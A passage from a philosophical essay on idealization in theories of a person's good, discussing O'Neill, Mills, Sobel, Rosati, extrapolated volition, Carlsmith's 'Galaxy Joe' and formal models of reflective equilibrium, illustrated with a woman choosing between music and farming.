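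In *"Ideal Theory" as Ideology*, Charles Mills (2005) uses the distinction as O'Neill intended and gives it a larger political role. He wants a theory that takes account of the experience of women, people oppressed because of their race or class, and poor countries. He also wants it to apply to everyone, without concluding that each group has its own morality. If abstraction inevitably misrepresented people's lives, he could not have both. O'Neill's distinction allows him to keep general concepts and blame idealization for the misrepresentation. He argues that ideal theory is partly ideological, meaning that it reflects and helps preserve the privileges of some groups.

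Youjin Kong (2017), in *"Non-Idealizing Abstraction" as Ideology*, doubts that abstractions without idealization are as useful to Mills as he thinks. She suspects the idea takes too little account of the power relations that influence people's judgments about whose experiences matter. This is a more political version of Favara's complaint. Someone must decide which true predicates to keep, and a group that never experiences some hardship may leave it out without saying anything false.

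Leif Hancox-Li (2017), in *Idealization and Abstraction in Models of Injustice*, uses formal models to present Mills with a dilemma. Either a feature of a model counts as an idealization only relative to the modeller's purpose, or every model in political theory contains idealizations. In either case, Mills can't reject ideal theory for idealizing, since the charge would depend on the theorist's purpose or apply equally to the theories he prefers. Hancox-Li still agrees with Mills that philosophers should pay more attention to oppression by race, class and gender, but thinks there are better reasons for doing so.

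Thomas Schelling's 1971 model of segregation, which Hancox-Li cites, illustrates how a model's purpose matters to the distinction. Schelling imagined two groups of people who each want at least a certain share of their neighbours to be like them, and who move if the share is too low. Even if everyone would be content in a mixed neighbourhood, their moves can separate the groups almost completely. The model leaves out landlords who turn people away, as it should if we want to know whether people's preferences could produce segregation by themselves. But if someone uses it to conclude that preferences explain segregation in a city where landlords do turn people away, they have treated those landlords as if they didn't exist.

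The mistake in this example is in the conclusion about the city, and Olúfẹ́mi Táíwò (2022), in *Uncommon Features*, thinks such mistakes generally lie in what people infer from models. He builds on Hancox-Li's view that models don't make claims about the actual world. People make such claims when they draw what Táíwò calls "model-to-world inferences", and he thinks Mills should direct his criticism at bad inferences of this kind. His main example is Kwasi Wiredu, a Ghanaian philosopher who developed an ideal of democracy by consensus for African societies. Wiredu drew mostly on the history of the Ashanti and left out the histories of many countries where he hoped people might use the ideal. Táíwò sees this as a deliberate response to colonial rule and the continent's diversity, and denies that it shows indifference to oppression.

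O'Neill could agree with much of this, because her complaint was also about inferences. But on Táíwò's proposal, a critic should look for bad inferences from a model rather than false predicates in it, because a false predicate is harmless until someone relies on it, and a model without any can still lead to a false conclusion about the world.

### When an omission becomes an idealization

These disputes suggest a criterion, which is ours, not O'Neill's. An omission becomes an idealization when the thing described has the omitted feature but the conclusion depends on that feature being absent. We test for this by putting the feature back and checking whether the argument still supports its conclusion. The same omission can therefore be harmless in one argument and an idealization in another, so we accept the part of Hancox-Li's dilemma that makes the distinction depend on purposes.

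Take a block sliding down a slope. If the slope makes an angle θ with the ground, g is the acceleration due to gravity and μ measures the friction, the block accelerates at

> a = g(sin θ − μ cos θ).

On a 30° slope with no friction, the block accelerates at about 4.9 metres per second squared. If μ is 0.2, it accelerates at about 3.2. A physicist who leaves friction out can conclude that the block accelerates at no more than 4.9, because friction could only reduce the acceleration. But if she concludes that it accelerates at exactly 4.9, she relies on there being no friction. By O'Neill's definition, anyone who calls a real slope frictionless has idealized it. By our criterion, calling it frictionless matters only if the physicist uses that claim to reach the exact figure. The criterion also has to allow for degrees, since almost any result depends slightly on almost everything. On an icy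 slope with a μ of 0.01, the acceleration is about 4.8, and for most purposes the difference is too small to matter.

Suppose the designers of a pension scheme describe a worker without mentioning her sex. They can argue that employers should pay the pensions they promised, and the argument works for every worker. But they might also reason that a worker can pay into the scheme every month for forty years, and so require forty unbroken years for a full pension. They are then relying on her never having to stop work to give birth. They haven't said that the worker is a man, and they might not realize that they have assumed anything about her sex.

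Designers can also make the opposite mistake. If they plan to tell workers about the scheme by post, they assume that every worker has an address, another feature they never mentioned. The criterion should therefore cover any conclusion that depends on a tacit false assumption about an omitted feature, whether the assumption removes something or adds it.

The assumption that a deliberator is calm is harder to classify. After an evening of phone calls from her relatives, Ana isn't calm, so a theorist who describes her as calm tonight says something false. On a quiet Sunday morning the same description may be true. Some conclusions about her, such as that she can't live on the farm while studying abroad, don't depend on her mood. But suppose the theorist finds that she is reluctant to leave only when she is upset, and concludes that she really wants to go. Ignoring her distress seems reasonable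 if the phone calls cause it. But if she is upset because leaving her parents would be a real loss, her distress may be part of how she cares about them, and by ignoring it he has left out some of what he was supposed to weigh. He can use the criterion to find out that his conclusion depends on her being calm, but not to decide which explanation of her distress is correct.

A theorist who supposes full information has less room to abstract. Nobody is fully informed, so the supposition is never true of Ana. If no further fact would change what she wants, the theorist can drop the supposition and consult her actual preferences. If some fact would change them, his conclusion depends on ignoring a gap in her knowledge that she really has. By our criterion, an extrapolated-preference account idealizes whenever it corrects someone's preferences.

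This is true even of the man with the bottle of petrol, because we remove his false belief. Few people would object to that, so we can't reject a conclusion just because it depends on an idealization. The criterion identifies where the theorist needs the bridge premise. The premise is easy to accept in the petrol case, because the man wants gin and would correct his mistake if he smelled the bottle. A theorist who says what Ana would want if she knew everything about forty years as a musician and forty years as a farmer relies on the same premise, but Ana has no similar way to check whether the theorist is right.

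## Whether a reasoner's capacities can be idealized as conditions can

Extrapolated-preference theorists can reply to O'Neill that they describe only what Ana would want if she were fully informed, and never claim that she is. O'Neill's complaint then becomes a doubt about the bridge premise, that is, about why Ana's good should depend on the wants of someone with knowledge and abilities she lacks.

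Murphy (1999), in *The Simple Desire-Fulfillment Theory*, compares this doubt with an old one about hypothetical contracts. Critics of Rawls such as Ronald Dworkin asked why an agreement among imaginary people should bind real ones. Ana doesn't owe rent on a lease she would have signed last spring if someone had offered it to her. The comparison is only partly fair, because contracts bind people through their agreement, while a glass of water can be good for Ana without her agreeing to anything. So a desire she would have might still bear on her good, but the theorist has to explain why it does.

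Loeb (1995), in *Full-information theories of individual good*, traces the appeal of these theories to two intuitions. One is that a person's good must have some link to what motivates her. The other, which he calls the "epistemic intuition", is that her motives improve when she understands the facts. The two fit together easily in the petrol case, but the more a theorist improves Ana's grasp of her options, the less certain it is that the resulting motives are still hers.

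### Why falsity is not the difference

Suppose Ana has slept badly all week. She is not rested, does not know everything about the two lives she might lead, and does not remember every conversation she has ever had. Changing any of these would make a false description of her true. If that were a reason to distrust an improvement, we would have to distrust all three.

Improvements in conditions can be as extreme as improvements in capacities. Nobody is ever fully informed, just as nobody ever has a perfect memory. Ana is rested on other nights, but this shows only that being rested is a modest improvement, not that conditions differ from capacities in this respect.

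*Ideals From A Distance*, a dissertation in defence of idealization, argues more generally that idealizing is neither necessary nor sufficient for the faults that critics blame on it, such as failing to guide action. Two examples make this plausible. The advice to practise for fourteen hours a day needn't rest on any false description of Ana, yet she can't follow it. The advice to drink clear fluids comes from an idealized Lonnie, but the actual Lonnie can easily follow it.

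### Three ways to draw the line

A natural proposal is that improving someone's conditions removes obstacles to using her abilities, while improving her capacities adds to those abilities. A night's sleep lets Ana use an ability to reason that she already had, which is why we readily accept her rested judgment over her tired one.

But whether a change removes an obstacle depends on what we take to be the reasoner's unobstructed state. Suppose Ana had an excellent memory until a concussion last year, and her cousin's memory was never excellent. A treatment that gave them both the same excellent memory would remove an obstacle for Ana but give her cousin a new capacity. It would be strange if this difference meant that only Ana's judgments after the treatment counted for more.

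The theorist could use a normal human being as the standard for both women, as people do with colour. Norlin (1995), in a review of work by Connie Rosati, describes the usual account, on which a thing is yellow if it would look yellow to a certain kind of person under certain conditions. But he adds that in a theory of someone's good, the natural choice for the "certain kind of person" is that person herself. If so, it is hard to see why an average person's memory should set the limit for Ana.

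Another proposal allows only improvements that the person could attain. Brandt restricts the facts to those available in his patient's day, and Norlin suggests reading "full information" as everything a person is capable of knowing. Either restriction would keep the improved Ana recognizably human. Loeb objects that limiting the relevant facts to the science of the day makes a person's good depend implausibly on when she lives. If Ana had lived before anyone knew that dust from mouldy hay can damage the lungs, no one could have warned her, but the farm would have been just as bad for her health.

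Requiring only that changes be attainable also allows changes that nobody would call improvements. Ana could probably stop caring about music by drinking heavily for ten years. And if a company began selling a drug that doubled people's memories, new improvements would become attainable overnight, but it would be odd if what was good for Ana changed because of a product she never took.

The most promising proposal is to check whether Ana's new verdict still comes from her own way of judging. The verdict is hers if she reaches it by weighing the things she already cares about as she already weighs them, only with better material, and someone else's if the change in her capacities has replaced what she cares about or how she weighs it. *Integrity, the Self, and Desire-Based Accounts of the Good* contains a related idea, that the ends by which we judge someone's life must not be completely alien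 to her own.

This test doesn't separate conditions from capacities. Remembering better what her father said when she made her promise would improve Ana's capacities, but she could still judge his words as she does now. A year in a remote camp where everyone praised her whenever she spoke well of farming would change only her circumstances, but we would distrust the wants she came home with.

The test is also hard to apply, because people's limits influence what they care about. Murphy quotes Sobel's remark that these limits "play a fundamental role in shaping our capacity to value". Ana may want to live near her parents partly because her memories of childhood are patchy and the house brings them back. If she could relive any afternoon of her childhood at will, she might care less about going home. Perhaps she would have learned that she only ever wanted the afternoons, or perhaps her improved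 memory would have weakened an attachment to the house and the people in it. We can't tell which without interpreting what she cares about now.

### From a night's sleep to a mind the size of a galaxy

A series of larger and larger changes to Ana shows where the three proposals agree.

| Change | Removes an obstacle or adds a power? | Could she attain it? | Does her own way of judging still do the work? |
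|---|---|---|---|
| A night's sleep | Removes an obstacle | Yes | Yes |
| The farm's accounts and the conservatory's employment figures | Removes an obstacle, if ignorance is one | Yes | Yes |
| The best memory any human has had | Adds a power | Probably not | Probably |
| Vivid imagination of forty years in each life | Adds a power | No | Unclear |
| Everything an advanced AI knows, at the speed it thinks | Adds powers | Not with existing technology | Unclear |
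| A brain the size of a galaxy | Adds powers | No | No one could tell |

All three proposals allow the sleep and the accounts. They differ on the memory, which adds a power that Ana will probably never have but might leave her judgment intact. The fourth change, which Sidgwick's definition requires, is more like the changes below it than like the accounts. As Arbital describes it, CEV requires the fifth change and more.

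We could make the steps much smaller, so that no single one looked like the point at which Ana stopped judging for herself. A theorist might then argue that if each version of her can trust the next, the first can trust the last. But small risks add up. Suppose there are 100 steps, and each has a 1% chance, independent of the others, of changing what she cares about in a way that her original self would reject. The chance that none of them does so is

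> 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37.

Even if each version of Ana were 99% confident about the next step, the original should still expect to lose something important along the way. She could lower the risk by examining the result of each step before taking another, as the person in Christiano's proposal can, but by the fiftieth step the Ana doing the examining would already have changed forty-nine times.

Small changes can add up to a large difference even when there is no sharp boundary along the way. A man can go bald one hair at a time, but a full head of hair is still different from none. So a theorist who wants to idealize capacities can't justify a large improvement just by showing that it consists of small ones.

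### The same fact, represented differently

Velleman (1988), in *Brandt's Definition of Good*, raises a difficulty with giving Ana information. The same fact can move people differently depending on how they represent it. Suppose she learns that one in five of the conservatory's graduates joins an orchestra. She might think of this as a percentage, picture the one who succeeds taking her seat on the stage, or picture the other four reading their rejection letters. These thoughts all represent the same fact, but they could easily leave her wanting different things.

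Brandt requires Ana to represent the facts in an ideally vivid way. This doesn't settle which picture she should use, since the successful graduate and the four rejected ones can be equally vivid. Even if her imagination were strong enough to hold every picture in mind at once, what she wanted would still depend on how strongly each one affected her. If the theorist instead lets her represent facts however she normally does, he can't correct Sidgwick's champagne drinker, whose trouble comes from how he normally thinks about tomorrow's headache.

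Turning the improved self into an adviser doesn't help either, because an adviser also has to represent the facts somehow. Nor does making the improvement more modest, since even a single fact has to reach the reasoner in some form. So Velleman's argument applies to conditions as much as to capacities, and a theorist can't escape it by supplying information and leaving the reasoner alone. The problem does little harm when every sensible representation has the same effect. The man with the petrol will put the bottle down whether he reads the label, smells the contents or hears a warning from the barman. But the effect of Ana's statistic depends on which of two ways she pictures it, and neither is a mistake.

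### Living every life in order to compare them

Most of these theories require the improved person to know what each possible life would be like. Sobel (1994), in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, argues that this makes the approach "unworkable". *Against utilitarianism*, by the pseudonymous researcher Gwern, reconstructs his argument by considering how the improved person could come to know:

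- She could study reports of each life without living any of them. But some experiences may teach things that no report contains.
- She could live one life after another. But a woman who has already spent forty years as a musician can't discover what farming is like for someone who hasn't.
- She could live each life, forget it before the next one, and recover all the memories at the end. Sobel considers this the most plausible method.

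*Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV* (Muehlhauser and Williamson 2012) describes four objections that Sobel raises. Two concern the amnesia method. When her memories return, the person looks at each life from a point of view very different from the one she had while living it, so she may misjudge it. The procedure might also drive her insane. The third objection is that a person's outlook changes over time, so the improved Ana of seventeen and the improved Ana of sixty may give opposite advice. The fourth is that someone who has had unlimited knowledge and intelligence might see an ordinary life as we would see our own after severe brain damage, and conclude that her ordinary self would be better off dead.

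A theorist might stipulate that the improved person stays sane, but Muehlhauser and Williamson reply that anyone similar enough to Ana to set a standard for her might go mad. A mind that could live a thousand lives without strain might have to be so unlike hers that we could learn little about her good from its preferences. Gwern dismisses Sobel's worries about madness and contempt as anthropomorphic, which is reasonable if the adviser is a machine built to give good advice, but less so if the adviser is supposed to be Ana.

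The judge also may not need to live the lives at all. Gwern reports that Anton Tupa, in a 2006 dissertation, argues that she could assess a life perfectly from facts she could state in words, without taking up the point of view of the person living it. Tupa doubts that knowing what an experience is like involves any evaluation. If he is right, reports are enough and the amnesia is unnecessary. His view works well for some questions, such as whether Ana would keep her promise in a given life, but less well for Sobel's pineapple, where the taste itself makes him want more.

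Yudkowsky, commenting on Muehlhauser and Williamson's essay, also doubts that the adviser should feel every life from the inside. A version of him addicted to heroin would think heroin an excellent idea, and he doesn't want that opinion to count in favour of giving him any. He would have the adviser judge possible lives by his present values, including those about acquiring new desires. This keeps the adviser from favouring whichever life produces the strongest cravings. But it could also stop Ana from learning that farming offers a satisfaction she doesn't yet know how to value. Yudkowsky admits that his proposal shifts Sobel's difficulty without solving it, because someone must still specify how a person's present values apply to experiences she has never had.

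#### Whether the adviser may make mistakes

Gwern finds a hidden premise in Sobel's argument, that the adviser must never err, and uses Rice's theorem from computer science to show how demanding it is. The theorem holds that no program can decide correctly, for every program, whether its behavior has a given property, unless all programs have that property or none do. If we treated lives as programs and being a good life as a property of this kind, no adviser that a computer could run would judge every life correctly. But requiring an infallible judge would also rule out almost any moral system. For example, someone who accepts a duty never to switch off a conscious computer may be unable to work out whether the computer in front of her is conscious. Gwern concludes that we should drop the requirement.

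Stephen Campbell, whose 2006 master's thesis Gwern also summarizes, similarly concedes that his judge's ranking of lives need not be perfectly precise, though it must be accurate. The judge compares lives in pairs and uses points to settle ties and circular rankings. Campbell notes that we accept such imprecision in ordinary life, where people compare flavours of ice cream with no guarantee that their order is exactly right.

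These replies help anyone who treats the adviser as a source of evidence. A doctor can be worth consulting even if she is sometimes wrong. On a constitutive view, though, the improved Ana can't be wrong about which life is better. The danger is that she will have no single preference, or several that conflict. Some readers of the two essays answered that a good theory should leave some cases undecided, just as a definition of baldness shouldn't draw a line at an exact number of hairs. That reply is fair when two lives are nearly equal. But if Sobel is right, the undecided cases will include choices between lives as different as a musician's and a farmer's, where Ana most needs an answer.

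#### A parliament of possible selves

Muehlhauser and Williamson distinguish two uses of an improved self. Ideal advisor theories are meant to define what is good for someone, so their answers have to be plausible in every case. "Personal CEV", their name for applying Yudkowsky's proposal to one person, is meant to help an AI find out with reasonable accuracy what is good for that person.

Muehlhauser and Williamson then apply Bostrom's idea of a parliament to a single person. An AI would simulate many versions of Ana, starting from different times in her life and developing along different paths. Some would become delegates, who vote and trade with one another. No delegate would have to live more than one life, so none would need amnesia, and the voting would combine the views of Ana at different ages into one decision. They conclude that this model avoids three of Sobel's objections.

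They admit that the parliament has its own problems. If people must live some lives in order to judge them, no delegate can compare her own life with all the others. And if most of the possible paths led to madness, delegates whom the AI picked at random might form an insane majority. They think the gap in the delegates' experience might rule out using the parliament to define someone's good, but needn't prevent an AI from reaching a satisfactory decision. The parliament also reduces the demands on each reasoner by relying on a procedure for combining many, and the result may depend on that procedure, as it did with the votes of Ana's hundred copies.

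The parliament doesn't remove the fear that improved selves would think ordinary people better off dead, since every delegate might think so. Yudkowsky suggests that this opinion comes from judging outcomes as gains or losses from one's present position. People typically mind a loss about 2 to 2.5 times as much as they enjoy an equal gain, and experimenters can use this asymmetry to produce circular preferences. He argues that making someone's preferences consistent would therefore already require removing the asymmetry. The adviser would then no longer see Ana's life as a terrible loss compared with its own, and could see that a small improvement would bring her great joy.

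This answer to the objection is plausible, but it works by changing how the adviser weighs things. If Ana gives losses more weight than gains, that is part of how she judges. An adviser without that tendency might be more consistent, but might also care less than Ana does about what she would lose by leaving home.

### Whether a fully informed person has a point of view

Rosati defended idealization in her reply to O'Neill, but her earlier paper, *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good* (1995), rejects the version that relies on full information. She describes that version as an attempt to lift us out of our limited perspectives into an "unlimited bird's-eye perspective". She argues that the actual person may not care what someone with that perspective wants, and that no one could have it while keeping a point of view of her own.

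Norlin explains the first argument with a woman who freely tells her friends their faults. Her improved self must be able to empathize with them to understand fully how much this hurts, and would then want her to be gentler. But if the woman lacks empathy, she may not care what her improved self wants. Norlin compares her to someone who hates chocolate and has no need to order a chocolate pie just because an imaginary, chocolate-obsessed self wants her to.

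Railton's adviser can allow for a person's lack of empathy, as it allows for the squash player's rage, and recommend only what she can manage. The advice then doesn't assume she has already improved. But the adviser's concern for her friends may still influence what it recommends, so Railton hasn't shown why the advice should matter to her.

Another response is to deny that something can be good for a person in itself only if she is capable of caring about it. Sarch (2010) considers five arguments that Rosati offers for this requirement and concludes that none of them succeeds. If he is right, the woman's indifference doesn't show that the advice is mistaken. This reply is awkward for extrapolated-preference theorists, though, because they wanted to link a person's good to her motives. If something can be good for her although she could never care about it, they need another reason to ask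 what any version of her would want. Loeb similarly objects that Railton's idealization undermines the link with motivation that Railton set out to preserve.

For Rosati, a person's good must be something they would care about under "ordinary optimal conditions", when they are free of emotional distress and aware of the available information. So she accepts some idealization of conditions but objects to the much greater powers of the ideal adviser.

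She also thinks full-information accounts can't deal properly with questions about what kind of person to be, because they identify someone with her current system of motives. A woman may hold an ideal, such as becoming more patient, that conflicts with most of her present desires. Beaulieu, in *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, replies that such ideals are themselves part of her system of motives. This lets the theorist count them but doesn't tell him how much an ideal should count when it conflicts with everything else she wants, so the improved self might still ignore it.

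#### A person who could appreciate anything

Rosati's second argument is that the fully informed adviser may be impossible. Choosing between flavours of ice cream is easy to imagine, because a person's tastes will be the same whether she eats liquorice or peach. Choosing between whole lives is harder to imagine. Norlin's example is a choice between a life of sympathetic attention to others and a life of deliberate insensitivity. Each develops some sensibilities and stifles others, and an ordinary person has to be a certain sort of person to appreciate either. Someone who could fully appreciate both would have to change her character so completely from one to the other that she might have no stable personality left with which to prefer one of them.

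Ana's choice raises the same problem in a milder form. Her improved self must feel how much a badly played phrase can matter to appreciate life as a musician, and feel content on an evening when nobody plays anything to appreciate life on the farm. Perhaps she can do each in turn, but she must compare the lives using one set of concerns or the other, or some third set that belongs to neither life.

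Norlin thinks Rosati has shown only that such a person is very hard to imagine, not that she is impossible. According to Gwern, Beaulieu argues that with enough memory someone could appreciate different points of view, and that we should welcome changes in her desires as she learns more. That may be enough to make the adviser possible, but it leaves open which of her many remembered outlooks belongs to the person who finally chooses. A retired actor can remember what it was like to play both a miser and a saint, but he doesn't use the miser's values to decide how to spend his money, and his own values can't come from either part.

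Improving the person only within her limits, as Norlin suggests, avoids both of Rosati's arguments against full information, and Norlin thinks Rosati might accept the resulting account. The account also avoids Sobel's problems with amnesia, because nobody has to live more than one life. But it doesn't avoid Velleman's problem, and it may no longer determine which life is better for Ana. If she knew everything she is capable of knowing, she would know more about her choice than she does now, but she still couldn't experience forty years of either life.

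Murphy goes further and rejects the appeal to what people would want if they were better informed. He would define a person's good by what she actually desires. He can answer the petrol case by saying that the man actually wants gin and that drinking petrol won't satisfy that desire. He also doesn't have to explain why an improved self has authority. But Sobel's pineapple case is harder for him, unless a more general desire for pleasant tastes explains why eating pineapple would be good for Sobel.

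#### Human psychology and possible minds

Many of Loeb's other objections concern human limits. Learning all the relevant facts could take several lifetimes, and a person's judgments would keep changing as new information came in. As Gwern presents the dispute, Loeb appeals to the laws of human psychology to answer the reply that a sufficiently powerful mind would not have these difficulties. A person who took in everything without becoming tired or confused would break those laws, so it is unclear what we are supposing when we ask what she would want.

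Gwern doesn't accept this, because the laws of physics allow many kinds of mind and human psychology describes only one. This seems right about which minds are possible, but it doesn't help us decide what *Ana* would want, since we learn about her preferences from how her own psychology works. If she practises until her fingers hurt, we may conclude that music matters a great deal to her. We can use that evidence to predict what she would do after a good night's sleep, but it is much weaker evidence about a mind that never gets tired, never feels pain and can hear any symphony by thinking of it.

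### Galaxy Joe, and a dog with full information

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith imagines an extreme case of this problem. "Galaxy Joe" is a version of himself who has been improved until he has full information and an optimal brain the size of a galaxy. Galaxy Joe's favourite world consists of elaborate patterns of light moving among tiny mirrored machines, which are computing something the ordinary Joe has no concept of. Galaxy Joe says that it is a little like happiness, though probably not conscious. The ordinary Joe is inclined to create a world full of happy puppies instead, but Galaxy Joe warns him that this would be a dreadful mistake.

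Carlsmith can't tell whether galaxy Joe has seen something precious that Carlsmith is too limited to appreciate, or has turned into an alien. In other cases, we often trust people whose reasons we don't understand. Patients can rely on a surgeon without following her explanation, because they can find out whether her earlier patients recovered. Carlsmith has nothing comparable to check. He knows he would agree with galaxy Joe if he went through the same process, but he would also agree if the process had brainwashed him.

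Treating galaxy Joe as an adviser doesn't help the ordinary Joe either, since galaxy Joe is already giving advice and knows exactly who will receive it. Stipulating that galaxy Joe cares about him wouldn't help, because a devoted alien could make the same recommendation. Evidence that the ordinary Joe's own way of judging had survived the process would help, but by the time he needs it, galaxy Joe may be the only one who can understand it.

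Carlsmith also asks what an ant or a dog would value if it had full information. We could try to answer by describing a galaxy-sized mind that began as an ant, but engineers might produce many such minds from the same ant, depending on how they gave it language, foresight and an interest in anything besides food and the nest. Nothing about the ant seems to favour one of these minds. Muehlhauser and Williamson distinguish an idealized agent, defined by the traits it ends up with, from an extrapolated agent, reached by a specified process of change from the original. Specifying a process might leave only one mind, but the choice of process would then determine most of what that mind wanted.

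Few of us would tell an owner deciding whether to put down her old dog, Fido, to consult a vast intelligence that had once been Fido. People differ from dogs in ways that may matter here. Ana can want a better memory, understand some of the reasons for having one, and object if the result frightens her. This gives her some say over how she changes, which Fido can't have. But she stops understanding the changes long before the end of the series, and from then on she is no better able than Fido to judge whether the next one is an improvement.

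Smaller improvements make sense even for a dog. Antifreeze tastes sweet, and a dog that laps it up may die. If he had known what it would do to him, he would have left it alone, because he already dislikes pain and sickness. His owner can rely on that when she mops up a puddle of it, since she only has to suppose that he knows one more fact and has the same wants.

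## Whether the form of deliberation can be idealized

A theorist who leaves Ana's memory and imagination as they are still has to specify the form of her deliberation, and it is hard to say what would improve it. It isn't obvious, for example, that she reasons better if she thinks about the farm before the conservatory. This difficulty remains even though the form might seem easier to idealize than her capacities, since a different order or weighing rule needn't require any powers she lacks.

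### The order in which Ana settles her conflicts

To illustrate the problem, suppose Ana's wish to live near her parents has a strength of 3, her wish to study at the conservatory has a strength of 4, and her commitment to the farm has a strength of 5. Studying at the conservatory conflicts with each of the other two, but she could live near her parents and keep her commitment to the farm. Whenever two commitments conflict, Ana drops the weaker one.

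If she first compares living near her parents with the conservatory, she gives up living near her parents, because 3 is less than 4. She then compares the conservatory with the farm and gives up the conservatory, which leaves only the farm. If she first compares the conservatory with the farm, she gives up the conservatory. Nothing then conflicts with living near her parents, so she keeps both that commitment and the farm.

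This is a case of path dependence. Ana starts with the same commitments and follows the same rule each time, but her final commitments depend on the route she takes. She runs the farm either way, but if someone offered her a cheaper house an hour's drive from her parents, the Ana who had kept only the farm would have no reason to refuse it.

The first route goes wrong because Ana gives up living near her parents for the sake of the conservatory and then doesn't go to the conservatory. We can correct this by adding a step in which, whenever she drops a commitment, she restores any commitment she gave up earlier that no longer has a rival. Both routes then lead to her parents and the farm. We can defend this step without any view about which life is better for Ana, since it only stops her from giving something up for nothing. A constitutive theorist can therefore accept it, and to that extent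 can idealize the form of deliberation.

### Two rules that disagree

Now suppose the conservatory has a strength of 6. It outweighs her parents and the farm each taken alone, so Ana drops both, whichever she considers first. The extra step restores neither, because the conservatory is still there, and she goes abroad. If she instead chooses the consistent set of commitments with the highest total strength, she goes home, because her parents and the farm have a total of 8.

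If *p*, *c* and *f* are the strengths of her commitments to her parents, the conservatory and the farm, the two rules are:

If we compare pairs, we choose the conservatory when *c* is greater than both *p* and *f*. If we compare totals, we choose it when *c* is greater than *p* + *f*.

With *p* = 3 and *f* = 5, the rules disagree whenever *c* is between 5 and 8.

Each method has some merit. To compare pairs, Ana only has to rank her commitments, but to compare totals, she needs numbers that mean something when she adds them. If she can tell us only that the conservatory matters most and her parents least, strengths of 3, 5 and 6 describe her as well as 1, 2 and 6. Yet going home has the higher total with the first set, and the conservatory has the higher total with the second.

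Comparing pairs has a different weakness, because the result depends on how we count Ana's commitments. Perhaps her wish to go to the conservatory consists of three wishes of strength 2: to study with a great teacher, to play in an orchestra and to live abroad. Each of these is weaker than her commitment to her parents and her commitment to the farm, so she goes home. Splitting the wish doesn't change the totals, but if Ana cares about both the farm and her parents' company partly out of loyalty to her family, a total of 8 may count that loyalty twice.

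Thinking faster would not settle which rule Ana should use. She could apply both instantly and still find that she would go abroad under one and home under the other. Speed can, however, remove a reason for using a rule. Someone with 30 commitments has more than a billion possible combinations to consider, and might compare pairs only because she can't examine them all. If she could, she should stop comparing pairs. But if Ana compares pairs because she thinks no number of lesser commitments should outweigh her vocation, thinking faster gives her no reason to change. A better memory would help her recall which commitments she had dropped and why, but she would still need a rule about when to restore them.

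### Reflective equilibrium as a formula

Ana's two rules are crude. Philosophers who recommend reflective equilibrium have something subtler in mind, but they have rarely said exactly what it is. In *Making Reflective Equilibrium Precise*, Beisbart, Betz and Brun (2021) give a formal model with definite rules and run it on a computer.

The model starts from a fixed list of sentences about some topic, the negation of each sentence, and the valid arguments that link them. The reasoner's commitments are the sentences she accepts. A theory is a consistent set of sentences from the same list, which serve as principles. The model assigns three scores:

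- Account measures how closely her commitments match what the theory implies. The score falls if the theory contradicts a commitment or fails to imply it, or if she doesn't accept something the theory implies.
- Systematicity is higher for a theory with few principles and many consequences.
- Faithfulness measures how well she has kept her initial commitments. She loses nothing by adding new ones.

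The overall score is a weighted sum:

> Z(C, T | C₀) = w₁·A(C, T) + w₂·S(T) + w₃·F(C | C₀)

C stands for her current commitments, T for her theory and C₀ for her initial commitments. A, S and F stand for account, systematicity and faithfulness. The three weights add up to 1, and Beisbart and colleagues use 0.35, 0.55 and 0.10 in their main examples.

The reasoner alternates between two steps. She first keeps her commitments fixed and adopts the theory that gives the highest score, Z. Then she keeps the theory fixed and adopts the commitments that give the highest Z. She stops when neither step changes anything. Each step leaves Z at least as high as before, and there are only finitely many positions she could hold, so she always stops. She may not reach the highest possible score, because each step revises only her theory or only her commitments. In a sample of 500 random starting positions,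 95% of the runs reached the highest possible score.

In one example, which resembles Ana's predicament, the reasoner accepts five sentences, numbered 3 to 7. She could adopt principle 1, which implies sentences 3, 4 and 5 and the negation of 6, or principle 2, which implies 5, 6 and 7 and the negation of 4. Each principle implies three of her commitments and contradicts one, and she can't adopt both because they contradict each other. The two resulting equilibria have equal scores, so the program picks one at random. But if she had started with the negation of sentence 6 instead of sentence 6, principle 1 would have implied four of her commitments, and there would have been no tie.

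Ties would not matter much if the weights had an obvious justification. Suppose Ana is considering two outlooks. One keeps all her initial commitments and uses several separate principles to explain most of them. The other has a single principle, that family comes first, and drops the commitments that don't fit it. The table gives each outlook invented scores. The first set of weights comes from Beisbart and colleagues, and the second from later simulations that give more weight to account and less to systematicity.

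| Outlook | Account | Systematicity | Faithfulness | Z with weights 0.35, 0.55, 0.10 | Z with weights 0.55, 0.35, 0.10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Several principles | 0.9 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.690 | 0.770 |
| Family comes first | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.725 | 0.705 |

Under the original weights, Ana should put her family first, but under the later ones she should keep her several principles, even though nothing about her has changed.

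Beisbart and colleagues see that they need an account of the weights and mention three possibilities. The method itself might require particular weights, the right weights might vary with the topic and context, or each person might choose her own. For the first, they suggest looking for the weights that give the most plausible results. That makes sense for someone testing a method of justification against clear cases, but a constitutive theorist who picked weights because they gave plausible verdicts about Ana's life would be relying on a prior view of what is good for her. Letting Ana choose avoids this, but only if she has a settled view about how much simplicity should count relative to fidelity to her starting point, and few people do.

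The model also distinguishes equilibrium as a state from the process of reaching it. Someone who cares only about the state can replace the two alternating steps with any search that finds the highest score more often, but someone who thinks the steps justify the result has to accept it even when a better-scoring state exists. A constitutive theorist faces the same choice. If the highest-scoring state determines Ana's good, the path to it matters only when there is a tie. But a theorist who thinks the process determines her good has to accept that a run stopping short of the highest score determines it just as fully as one that reaches it.

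### How often simulated reasoners agree

The later weights in the table come from *Does reflective equilibrium help us converge?* (Freivogel 2023), which uses the same model to test the common complaint that people who start the method in different places will end in different places. Freivogel chose weights with which the process often reaches a "full" equilibrium, a highest-scoring state in which the reasoner accepts exactly what her theory implies.

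Freivogel generated 13,000 random sets of arguments about seven sentences and gave each set two random starting positions. Of these 26,000 cases, 13,621 led to at least one full equilibrium, and 10,440 of those (77%) led to only one. In the other 23%, the same starting commitments, arguments and weights could lead to different full equilibria, depending on how the program broke ties. Agreement was much rarer between different starting positions. In 2,444 pairs, each position led to a single full equilibrium, but both positions led to the same one in only 648 of those pairs (27%).

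Breaking ties is the only source of path dependence in the model, as Freivogel points out in a note. At each step the reasoner compares every possible theory or set of commitments. Ana's first result depended on order because she settled conflicts one at a time, which the model's reasoner never does. So the model already idealizes the form of deliberation, and its figure of 23% may well understate how often people's conclusions depend on their route. A reasoner who can accept, reject or ignore each of seven sentences has 2,187 positions to compare. Freivogel mentions a realistic application of the method with more than 100 elements, which would allow over 10⁴⁷ positions.

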